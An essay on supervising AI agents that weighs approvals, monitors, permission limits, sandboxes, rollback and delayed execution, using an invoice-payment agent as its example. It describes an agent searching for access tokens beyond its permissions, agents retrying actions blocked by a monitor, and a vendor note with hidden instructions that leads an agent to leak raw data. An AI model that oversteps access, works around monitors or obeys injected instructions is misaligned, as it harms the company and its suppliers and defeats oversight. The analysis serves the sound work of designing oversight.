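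Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent errors. Experienced users should have done worse if supervising agents quickly weakened their judgement, or better if they learned to compensate. But with 36 participants and self-reported experience, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. A better test would follow the same supervisors for a year and compare them with colleagues who still did the work by hand.

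Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while its plan unfolds. They accept that better displays would help but doubt that any display can cure fatigue. This agrees with Passi and Singh's view that employers must give supervisors time and authority. The two works are not independent, however, because Passi is an author of both.

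### Deliberate friction and its cost

The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include deliberate friction, which makes the supervisor stop and think. The clerk might have to record her own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also suggest enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice without AI.

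These measures all take time. A 30-second question before each of 200 payments would add 100 minutes to the clerk's day, while the same question before three changes of bank details would add 90 seconds. Processing ten invoices a day by hand to keep her skills up, at five minutes each, would add another 50 minutes. Rotation also takes time, though less visibly, because each new supervisor has to learn what happened on the previous shift.

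Friction can also become routine, as approval prompts seem to have done for Anthropic's testers. A clerk who answers the same question every day may type "matches supplier record" without opening the record. Mitchell and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, and their paper reports no experiment on whether the remedies keep working with agents. They concede that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

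More checking can also be demoralising. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with relevant expertise to review an AI system's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases, where their judgement could make a difference. The workshops were small and tested an automated marker, but the result supports asking supervisors a few difficult questions rather than many easy ones.

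Some remedies don't depend on the supervisor noticing that her attention has slipped. A scheduled break happens whether or not she feels tired. A company can also plant known errors, such as a harmless forged invoice that its bank will refuse to pay, and see whether she catches them. Planted errors would test her attention better than counting clicks. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who dealt with silent errors spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed them, possibly because they had stopped to read and think.

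Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that a clerk judged on planted errors may learn to look only for those. The tests also take a long time to produce a reliable estimate. If the company plants one forged invoice a week and the clerk catches 30 of 50 in a year, her catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. Planting one every day would give a useful estimate within about ten weeks, but she would spend part of each day investigating planted invoices.

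## Permission limits, stops and undo

Some controls work even when the clerk isn't paying attention. A company can restrict what its agent may do, stop it automatically, undo its work, or delay its actions long enough for someone to cancel them. None of these requires her to decide at every step, but they take work to set up, and many reduce what the agent can do.

### Restricted permissions

The simplest limits apply to the agent's accounts. The invoice agent's login might let it read supplier records and pay approved suppliers, but not edit the records or add a supplier. If the agent tries to pay anyone else, the bank refuses, even if a forged email has misled the agent. An instruction to pay only approved suppliers would be weaker, because the model could misread or ignore it.

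The refusal is immediate, so the limit reduces waiting, but the company loses some capability and has to keep the supplier list up to date. If five new suppliers arrive each week and the clerk takes ten minutes to verify and add each one, she spends 50 minutes a week on the list, and each new supplier's first invoice waits until she has added that supplier.

A list of approved suppliers doesn't stop an agent from making a duplicate payment to one of them. An agent may also find access that nobody meant to give it. Anthropic describes one that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer's files for other access tokens.

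Harm can also come from a series of permitted steps. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a service failure. It reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to the engineers on call. The agent has permission for all three steps, but together they can put the key in the message.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run commands without affecting outside systems. The company gives the agent copies of the files it needs and little or no network access. If the agent deletes everything, it deletes only the copies, so it can work for hours without asking permission.

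Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A sealed sandbox would suit the invoice agent while it reads invoices and prepares a file of payments. But the agent would need a connection to a courier's website to check a delivery, and to the bank to pay anyone. The sandbox would no longer protect the company's money once the bank connection was open, though it would still protect the company's computers.

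Anthropic offers auto mode partly as an alternative to this upkeep, so it has a reason to emphasise the burden, and it doesn't say how many hours the upkeep takes. The work is probably small for an agent that does the same job every day and much larger for a programmer whose agent often needs different tools. Isolation can also fail because it is set up wrongly, as happened in several test environments in 2026.

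### What a blocked agent does next

Auto mode lets the agent continue after a refusal, because ending the whole task each time would be impractical for long jobs. Anthropic calls this "deny and continue". When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and returns control to a person, or ends the process if the agent is running without a user interface.

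The agent therefore usually needs only one retry after a false alarm. At the monitor's measured false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 blocks. A session that reaches the limit sooner probably deserves attention, because the agent is either stuck or repeatedly trying to do something the user doesn't want.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If a monitor misses 17% of harmful actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three versions has a 43% chance of getting at least one past it. Real attempts aren't independent, because a monitor that recognises one version will often recognise the next, but the added risk is still a reason to limit how many blocked attempts an agent is allowed.

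An agent blocked from one action may choose another that is no safer. If the invoice agent can't pay a new account, it could sensibly set the invoice aside for the clerk. But it could also ask the supplier for confirmation by replying to the forged email, and that reply might go to the forger.

Blocking actions can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes when the monitor is poor, even if the agent never has to wait for a human. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 82 long engineering tasks and, in one condition, had a small model review every action. As in auto mode, a blocked agent received the reason and had to find another way. With the reviewer, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed fell from 62.2% to 34.1%. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini showed no such loss, completing 33.7% without the reviewer and 36.2% with it. The experiment doesn't show how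 much harm the reviewer prevented.

### Spending and rate limits

A faster monitor or a better stop button shortens the time in which an agent can do harm. A spending or rate limit reduces how much harm the agent can do in that time, and the limit works before anyone notices a problem.

The 5,000-euro cap on each payment does little by itself, because 200 payments could still total a million euros. The company could add a total daily limit of 5,000 euros on payments to accounts whose details have recently changed. An agent trying to send 2,000 euros to a forged account every five minutes would then get two payments through before the bank refused the third. But a genuine supplier who has changed banks and is owed 8,000 euros would also have to wait.

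Rate limits slow the work more directly. At 40 seconds each, the agent can prepare 200 payments in about two hours and 13 minutes. If the company allows only 30 an hour, the same work takes six hours and 40 minutes. A rate limit would not stop a single forged payment.

A company can also limit computation, or stop a run that is making no progress. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that needed information from a colleague but sent its question to the wrong person. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also had an AI model review the records of 95 other failed runs, and it judged that a rule for ending stalled runs could have applied to 38 of them. They did not rerun the agents with such a rule.

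Stopping a stalled run saves computation but may abandon work that would have succeeded. Zhuang and colleagues ended a run after five consecutive submissions had failed on the same requirement. They then restarted 50 of these runs from where they had stopped, with a prompt to try a different approach. Only four succeeded, so stopping them had lost very little in this experiment.

### Stopping an agent partway

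A stop button has almost no downside until someone uses it, but stopping an agent partway through a job can leave things worse than if it had finished or never started.

Suppose the invoice agent is merging two records for the same supplier. It creates a combined record, deletes the two old ones and then moves 40 unpaid invoices to the new record. If the clerk presses stop after the deletion but before the move, the invoices are still linked to the deleted records, and the accounts department can't pay them until someone repairs the records.

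Databases can prevent this with a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all. If the agent halts halfway, the database discards the unfinished changes. But a transaction in the company's database doesn't cover a payment at the bank. For work that spans both, the company can let the agent finish the current invoice before it stops. That delays the stop by up to forty seconds here, so an emergency button may still need to halt the agent at once.

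Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". The obligations for these systems were delayed and now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that the requirement suits agents. A kill switch that shuts a system down after certain events works only if someone can specify those events in advance, and an agent working alone in unfamiliar situations will often do something nobody listed. They add that the Act makes providers design oversight measures but barely obliges the companies using the systems to carry out those measures.

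The objection to kill switches is strongest for automatic ones, because a person can press stop for a reason nobody anticipated, if they notice it in time. Gardhouse and colleagues base their argument on the law and how agents work, and don't measure how often stops fail. Their doubt about the "safe state" is harder to answer, because someone has to define that state for each job before the agent starts.

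### Returning to a saved state

Rollback returns a system to a state it saved earlier. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, reports that researchers often claim their systems can recover but rarely demonstrate it. Zhuang and colleagues did measure recovery in their system, AgentRewind, which saves the agent's working memory and the files in its workspace each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the memory and files from that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

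| What the agent did after a failed submission | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on from where it was | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Started again with notes on its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Could return to a saved state | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows where the gain comes from. The agent had to repair software while preserving six deliberately damaged test files, but it ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. When it carried on, it could only create new damaged files, which didn't match the originals. Starting again restored the originals but lost the finished repairs each time. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the mistake and kept the repairs.

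Starting again, which needs no special system, accounted for more than half of the improvement over carrying on. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, where GPT-5.4 improved from 78.7% to 83.1%. In the team's own tasks, an automatic checker showed the agent which requirement it had failed, but the invoice agent would get no such message after paying a forged account.

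Incomplete rollback can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues rolled back the agent's memory but not its files, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% with no rollback. The agent's memory no longer included changes that were still in its files. Similarly, an invoice agent could pay an invoice, lose its memory of the payment and pay again. Wang and colleagues report that agents restored by current rollback systems can repeat payments.

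Saving states used to be slow enough to discourage frequent use. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured about 1.07 seconds per save in E2B, an existing sandbox system. At that speed, saving before each of a thousand actions would add 18 minutes. Their own system records only what has changed since the last save, typically about 0.005% of the files and 12% of the program's memory. A save takes about 11 milliseconds and happens while the agent is waiting for the model. A rollback takes about 2 milliseconds. On a task that required constant backtracking, the share of running time spent managing saved states fell from 39–51% to 1–2%. The reduction would be smaller for an agent that seldom backtracks.

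Fast rollback also lets a company see what a command does before deciding whether to keep its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for programming agents that saves the current state, runs a command, and then either keeps the result or rolls it back. This takes about half a second for a command the system allows and 1.5 seconds for one it blocks. The system could help with commands such as "python3 setup.py", whose text reveals little about what they do.

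Undo only helps if something recognises the mistake. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Boyang Yan, 2025) describes a small prototype that rolled back all 20 of the failures Yan induced, but only when a command reported an error. If a command had run without an error but done the wrong thing, its changes would have stayed in place. Copying the whole project beforehand also lengthened a software installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of 39%, although the paper gives the overhead as 14.5%.

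An agent may fail the same way again even after a quick and complete rollback. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 of the runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the mistake. This may be why GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 87.8% to 51.2% without AgentRewind's notes.

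If the agent emails a confidential file to the wrong supplier, rollback can restore the company's folder, but the supplier still has the file. AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. More generally, Gardhouse and colleagues point out that rollback needs a safe state to return to, and that irreversible actions may not leave one.

If an agent's action affects something outside the company, the company may be able to compensate with a second action, such as requesting a refund or cancelling a hotel room. The second action can fail or cost money, and other people may already have acted on what the agent did.

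### Holding actions back

Delayed execution postpones irreversible actions so that there is time to cancel them. In the earlier example of a forged account, the company lost about 7,200 euros in the 18 minutes before the clerk halted the agent. If it had held every payment for 20 minutes, it would have lost nothing, as long as halting the agent also cancelled the queued payments. A 20-minute delay hardly matters for an invoice due that day, but it is too long for a customer waiting in a chat.

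A company can also hold actions until the whole job is complete. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Their system makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

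Several designs were tested in 500 trials in which the job failed or ended early, so the email should not have gone out. The design that held the email until the job was complete sent none. One that acted first and compensated afterwards sent 400, and one that restored a saved state and tried again sent 200. In a separate set of trials where sending was correct, every design delivered all 500 emails. The software adds only microseconds, so the main drawbacks are the time an action spends in the queue and the roughly 17 lines of code needed to set up each tool.

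The protection depends on someone classifying each action correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email so that the system didn't hold it, 300 of the 500 escaped. An agent that can reach the mail server by another route would avoid the queue.

An action can be wrong even if the system holds it until the job is complete. The forged invoice could pass every stage, and the system would then release the payment. Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues, therefore checks the whole job before releasing anything. It keeps file changes in a temporary copy, holds outgoing messages, and traces which information each message came from. In the service-failure example, it can connect the message to the log that contained the secret key.

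Chen and colleagues report that Cordon intercepted all 45 of their risky test jobs before any harmful effect became permanent, while versions of existing defences intercepted 14. Because the team designed Cordon and adapted the rival methods itself, an independent test could well be less favourable. The team also reports that jobs finished about a quarter faster with Cordon than without it, but this excludes time spent waiting for approval.

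Some jobs end with two irreversible actions, such as a payment and an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way. The system has to release one first, and can't take it back if the second fails. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that their software can't prevent this unless the bank and the mail service support a shared commitment, which most don't. The invoice company should therefore release the payment first, since a missing email is easier to deal with than a missing payment that the supplier has been told to expect.

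## When a check is worth its delay

Every time a payment is held or sent to the clerk for approval, the check adds delay or work, and most payments have nothing wrong with them. A check is therefore worthwhile only if the few errors it catches would have done more harm than all the delay and work it adds.

Suppose that an action is wrong with probability p, that a check catches a share c of the errors, and that catching one avoids a loss L. On average the check saves p × c × L, so it is worth making when

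p × c × L > R + D + F

where R is the cost of the review, D is the cost of the delay and F is the average cost of false alarms. F depends on how often the check blocks a correct action and what it costs to sort that out.

If nobody can reverse the action, L is the whole loss. For a reversible action, L is the cost of undoing it plus any harm in the meantime. When the agent pays an honest supplier's 4,000-euro invoice twice, the supplier returns the money and the company loses perhaps 20 euros of the clerk's time. When the agent sends 4,000 euros to a forger by instant transfer, the company may lose all of it. The clerk can't know beforehand which kind of error will occur, so L has to be an average. If the company recovers nine in ten wrong payments at a cost of 20 euros each and loses the tenth entirely, the average loss on a wrong 4,000-euro payment is 418 euros.

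The option to undo an action reduces the loss only if somebody uses it. *Shall We Approve?* reports on 102 dangerous test runs with YoloFS, a file system in which the agent can revert its changes and nobody approves its commands. Three of the 66 runs in which the agent reverted something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it reverted nothing. The damage may have been easier to notice in the runs where the agent reverted something. Still, a company that assumed the only loss from an error was the effort of undoing it would have been wrong in about a third of these runs.

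### The invoice calculation

Suppose the invoice agent gets 1% of payments wrong, review and delay together cost 3 euros a payment, and there are no false alarms. (These values are invented.) If the clerk catches 80% of errors, the check breaks even when the loss per error is 3 / (0.01 × 0.8), or 375 euros. If she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous coding commands, it breaks even at about 2,206 euros.

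False alarms raise the threshold. If the clerk wrongly holds 2% of correct payments and each costs 20 euros to sort out, false alarms add about 40 cents to the average cost of a check. An automated monitor can have a far lower threshold because it costs little to run. The last row of the table assumes one cent of computation per payment and uses the error rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode.

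| Check | Errors caught | Cost per payment | Worth making when the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive clerk | 80% | 3.00 euros | 375 euros |
| Attentive clerk, with false alarms | 80% | 3.40 euros | 425 euros |
| Clerk who catches as little as the testers | 13.6% | 3.00 euros | 2,206 euros |
| Automated monitor, with false alarms | 83% | 0.09 euros | 11 euros |

A good monitor makes the clerk's check less valuable. Once the monitor has caught 83% of the errors, only 0.17% of payments are still wrong. If the clerk catches 80% of those, her review is worthwhile only when the loss from a wrong payment exceeds 2,206 euros, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence. If she did no better than Anthropic's testers, who stopped about 5% of the commands that auto mode let through, the threshold would be about 35,000 euros.

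### Acting, asking or doing nothing

People were weighing software's actions in this way long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, whichever had the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes to the user, weighted by their probability).

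An unwanted question usually annoys the user less than an unwanted action, but asking first wastes a little time when the user does want the action. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants the action is neither low nor high. The program needs two probability thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and a higher one between asking and acting.

For the invoice agent, let g be the probability that a payment is correct. Suppose that making a wrong payment loses 2,000 euros, that leaving a correct one unpaid costs 30 euros in late fees, and that a question costs 3 euros and always gets the right answer. The average costs are

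- pay: (1 − g) × 2,000
- ask: 3
- leave unpaid: g × 30

The agent should leave the invoice unpaid if g is below 10%, pay it if g is above 99.85%, and ask the clerk if g is in between. The upper threshold follows from the checking rule, with p equal to 1 − g and a reviewer who catches every error.

These thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption is worse when the user is concentrating on another task, and that failing to help is worse when she is in a hurry. He also found that people reading longer messages wanted more time before an offer of help, so LookOut waited longer before making one. An agent with a question about tomorrow's payment could wait to ask until the clerk has finished her current task.

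The method needs a much better probability estimate for payments than for calendars. If LookOut's estimate was off by half a percentage point, the user occasionally had to close a window. The same error in g changes the average cost of a 2,000-euro payment by 10 euros, more than three times the cost of asking.

### Why checking less can protect more

The calculation so far assumes the clerk catches the same share of errors however many payments she reviews. If her attention declines as she reviews more, each extra review also lowers the share of errors she catches in the others.

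Suppose that 20 of the day's 200 payments each have 5,000 euros at stake and the other 180 have 100 euros each. The agent still gets 1% wrong. If the clerk reviews only the 20 large payments and catches 17% of the errors, she prevents an expected loss of

20 × 0.01 × 0.17 × 5,000 = 170 euros

If she reviews all 200 and catches 5%, she prevents

0.01 × 0.05 × (20 × 5,000 + 180 × 100) = 59 euros

At 3 euros a review, checking only the large payments costs 60 euros and checking every payment costs 600. A clerk who checks every payment does ten times the work and prevents about a third as much loss.

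The catch rates come from Anthropic's test with coding commands, as reported by the blog Hyrax, and may be quite different for invoices. Using 5% for every review also exaggerates the decline, because that was the rate after 50 or more requests. If the large payments were spread evenly through the day, and the clerk caught 17% of errors in her first 50 reviews and 5% in the other 150, she would prevent about 94 euros of loss, still well short of 170. Reviewing everything would protect more only if her average catch rate stayed above 14.4%.

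The order of the reviews also matters a lot. If the clerk reviews the 20 large payments first and then the rest, she prevents about 183 euros of loss. Reviewing the 180 small payments costs 540 euros and prevents only 13 euros of that loss.

If the clerk responds to the requests by allowing everything, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* warns can happen, her catch rate falls to zero for the large payments too.

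People don't follow the rule closely when they use agents today. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of tool calls in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, involved some human oversight, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. For complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws, the share was 67%. The complex tasks probably allow more errors and, when they involve security flaws, more harm. But they also take many more steps, so approving each step would cause more delay. The figures don't include how much was at stake in each call, so we can't tell from them whether people were checking the wrong ones.

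### Questions from the agent

An agent can also choose when to involve a person. According to Darwin AI, a company that sells AI agents, Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on simple ones. The software company Cosmic reports from the same research that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

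Both companies treat this as a promising sign for safety. Asking more often on harder work is better than asking less, but it doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments. An agent that asked at random in 16.4% of turns would ask in about 16.4% of the turns where it was about to make a mistake. To find out whether Claude Code does better, researchers would need to know how many of its mistakes followed a question and how many of its questions changed what it did.

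An agent's reasons for asking are only a partial clue to when a check is worth its delay. Darwin AI lists a choice between approaches (35%), a need for diagnostic information (21%) and a vague request (13%). These are good reasons to ask, but they mostly concern what the user wants or what the agent lacks. An agent that has accepted a forged email may not sense that anything is missing, and so may have no reason to ask.

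Failed runs suggest that agents often overlook evidence that should have prompted a question. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues had an AI model review, something that contradicted the error appeared in the record before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it leaves out any that a timely question saved.

Wang and colleagues also found that errors typically enter 18% of the way through a run, but their symptoms appear much later. Asking a question near the start can prevent most of the work that would build on the mistake. The clerk needs the same few seconds at nine in the morning as at four in the afternoon to tell the invoice agent whether "overdue" includes disputed invoices, but by four the agent may have paid all the disputed ones.

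### Two equally accurate agents with different needs for review

An agent can finish its work and state how confident it is in the result, instead of asking a question. The company then accepts the confident answers and sends the others to a person. How much time this saves depends on whether the agent is less confident when it is wrong.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. The reliability of the system and its reviewers together is

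reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 on only 29.6%. If a clerk had to review the same shares of 200 daily invoices, at two minutes per review, using Sonnet 5 instead of GPT-5.4 would save about 38 minutes a day.

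The difference comes from the confidence scores. The published reliability estimates imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted answers were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a company can't use an accuracy table to choose the model that needs the least review.

Chatrath and colleagues qualified a system only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability reached 76%, so the two that qualified had estimated reliabilities well above that, at 82.8% and 85.6%. GLM-5.2 needed review for only 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because the lower end of its interval was 72.5%.

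However, no clinician reviewed the referred answers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of them would be correct after review. GPT-5.4's arrangement would still qualify if the true figure were as low as 80.5%, and Sonnet 5's if it were as low as 67.7%. The evidence on tired reviewers makes even lower figures a real possibility. The assumption also explains why every system needed review for more than 90% of cases at a target of 85%. The researchers added a five-point safety margin when they chose each threshold, which raised the requirement to 90%, the most that review could deliver under that assumption.

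A more informative confidence signal doesn't always reduce the review needed to meet a particular reliability target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for 33.9%. Qwen had no usable threshold close to the target, so the company would have to review more cases than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only five different confidence scores and could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case.

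### Rare disasters and unknown error rates

A 1% chance of losing 100 euros and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million euros both have an expected cost of one euro. The checking rule treats them alike, even though a company with half a million euros in the bank can absorb many 100-euro losses but can't cover a million-euro loss.

The framework of Chatrath and colleagues lets a company set a separate limit for such cases, either on the probability of a severe event or on the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases. If the invoice agent loses nothing on 99 days in 100 and 40,000 euros on the other, its average daily loss is 400 euros, but its average loss on the worst 1% of days is 40,000. A company that couldn't survive a loss that large could require a check even when the average didn't justify one. The hospital test didn't use such a limit, and counted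 every wrong answer equally, regardless of its consequences.

Often the company doesn't know p, but it can calculate how high p must be for the check to be worthwhile. For a payment with 5,000 euros at stake and a clerk who catches 80% of errors, p must exceed 3 / (0.8 × 5,000), or about one in 1,333. The company then only has to decide whether the agent makes errors more often than that.

A clean record can help show whether p is below one in 1,333. After n correct actions in a row, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so the company needs about 4,000 consecutive correct payments to be 95% confident that it is. At 200 payments a day, that takes 20 working days. If only the 20 large payments each day are a fair guide to other large payments, it takes 200 working days.

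For a loss of a million euros, the same calculation requires about 800,000 correct payments, which would take 4,000 working days, or 16 years. That is too long to wait to find out whether a check is needed. A company would do better to limit what the agent can pay, since a limit works without an estimate of p.

Past errors are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks and to new versions of the model, which may make different mistakes. A forger may appear the day after the 4,000th correct payment. Chatrath and colleagues limit their results to the kind of cases and the version of the system they tested. A company should keep reviewing a few small payments at random, even though each review costs more than it saves on average, because otherwise it won't find out when the error rate changes.

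### Steps that are harmful only together

The rule can also give the wrong answer when a company applies it to one action at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the estimated chance of error is close to zero, but sending the file breaks the user's instruction to share only the totals.

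Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
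| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last display traces which data went into the file and states the result in one sentence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Compared with the short description, it took people 17 seconds longer and raised the share of unsafe requests they stopped from 45% to about 76%. At 30 euros an hour, the delay costs 14 cents. People also refused more harmless requests, which would cost far more than the delay, an average of about 1.16 euros per request if each extra refusal cost 20 euros to sort out. If 1% of requests were unsafe, the display would therefore be worth using when the loss from an unsafe request exceeds about 420 euros.

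That estimate is rough, because people who know that many requests are unsafe may be more suspicious than a clerk who rarely sees one. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect added about eight percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fuller displays.

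A company can reduce this problem by applying the rule to whole outcomes. It can put the check where data or money leaves the company, and set L to the combined loss from all the steps that led there. Otherwise, a forger who learned that the clerk reviews only payments above 375 euros could send twelve invoices for 370 euros each. No single payment would justify a check, but the company would lose 4,440 euros in total. A 375-euro threshold on the total paid to each new account would trigger a check at the second invoice.

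### Losses that fall on other people

Horvitz's utilities measure value to the user of the software. That was reasonable for calendar software, where the user bore most of the consequences of a bad guess, but an invoice agent can harm people who had no say in whether to check its work.

Suppose the agent is about to email a file that has a 1% chance of containing suppliers' bank details. If it does, the company will lose 50 euros' worth of time on apologies, and the suppliers will lose 3,000 euros to fraud. A check by a clerk costs the company 3 euros and catches 80% of such errors, so it saves the company 40 cents on average. Counting the suppliers' losses, it saves 24.40 euros, about eight times its cost. A company that considers only its own accounts will skip the check.

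Delay can also harm outsiders. A small supplier waiting for approval of a large payment may have wages to pay that evening, while the company that holds the money loses nothing. A fair calculation has to include the harm to outsiders as well as to the company, and the people affected may be the only ones who know how large it is.

Some losses don't have a sensible price. A company could assign a sum to the exposure of an employee's medical records, but the employee might not accept any sum for the risk. The company can still use the rule to compare two checks that protect her equally well, but it shouldn't use the rule to decide that she needs no protection. Legal duties of oversight, such as those in the EU's AI Act, apply regardless of the result.

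## Matching oversight to risk and autonomy

Companies can rarely estimate how likely and how harmful every possible agent error is, so they sort agents, or the actions agents take, into classes and choose the oversight for each class. Regulators do much the same. These schemes often classify by the agent's autonomy and its risk, meaning how much harm it could do if it went wrong.

### Why risk and autonomy are separate

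An agent's autonomy can be high when the risk is low, and vice versa. Anthropic found both cases when it had a model score individual tool calls (single actions by agents) from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Automated health checks on computer systems, such as checking whether a company's servers are running, averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals, which an agent might do on a scientist's instructions and which could start a fire, averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy.

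Autonomy is also separate from ability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs unattended in the background. Anthropic's usage data give this some support. The longest turns in Claude Code lengthened smoothly from October 2025 to January 2026. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped at each release. But the product's users and their projects were also changing during this period.

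The two dimensions affect each other. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. It lists autonomy among the factors that raise likelihood, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. Severity depends on other factors, such as whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change records, and whether anyone can undo the changes. Giving the invoice agent more autonomy therefore makes an error more likely, but the worst error it can make stays the same unless it also gets more access.

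A company can adjust an agent's access and autonomy independently. IMDA illustrates this with versions of a software engineering agent. One can read any file to diagnose a fault but can't change anything, so it needs little supervision. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. A third browses the web and writes, tests and releases code on its own, which combines wide access with high autonomy.

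### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. The table applies their descriptions to the invoice agent. All five versions could use the same model and bank login.

| Level and user's role | How the agent works | What the clerk needs to see | What she can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | She processes the invoices and calls on the agent for help, such as finding an order | Each suggestion before the agent carries it out | The whole job |
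| 2. Collaborator | She and the agent divide up the invoices and work side by side | The shared plan and the agent's progress | The plan, and any of the agent's work, which she can take over |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for advice along the way | The plan, the results so far and the agent's questions | The direction of the work, by pausing the agent or asking for changes |
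| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or needs permission | Each request and what the action would do | Which actions need permission, and the answer to each request |
| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision | A log of its activity | An emergency off switch |

The clerk has less control at each successive level, but she needs at least as much information. As an operator, she knows what is happening because she does most of the work herself. As an observer, she depends entirely on the log, and if the log is poor, she can't tell when to use the switch.

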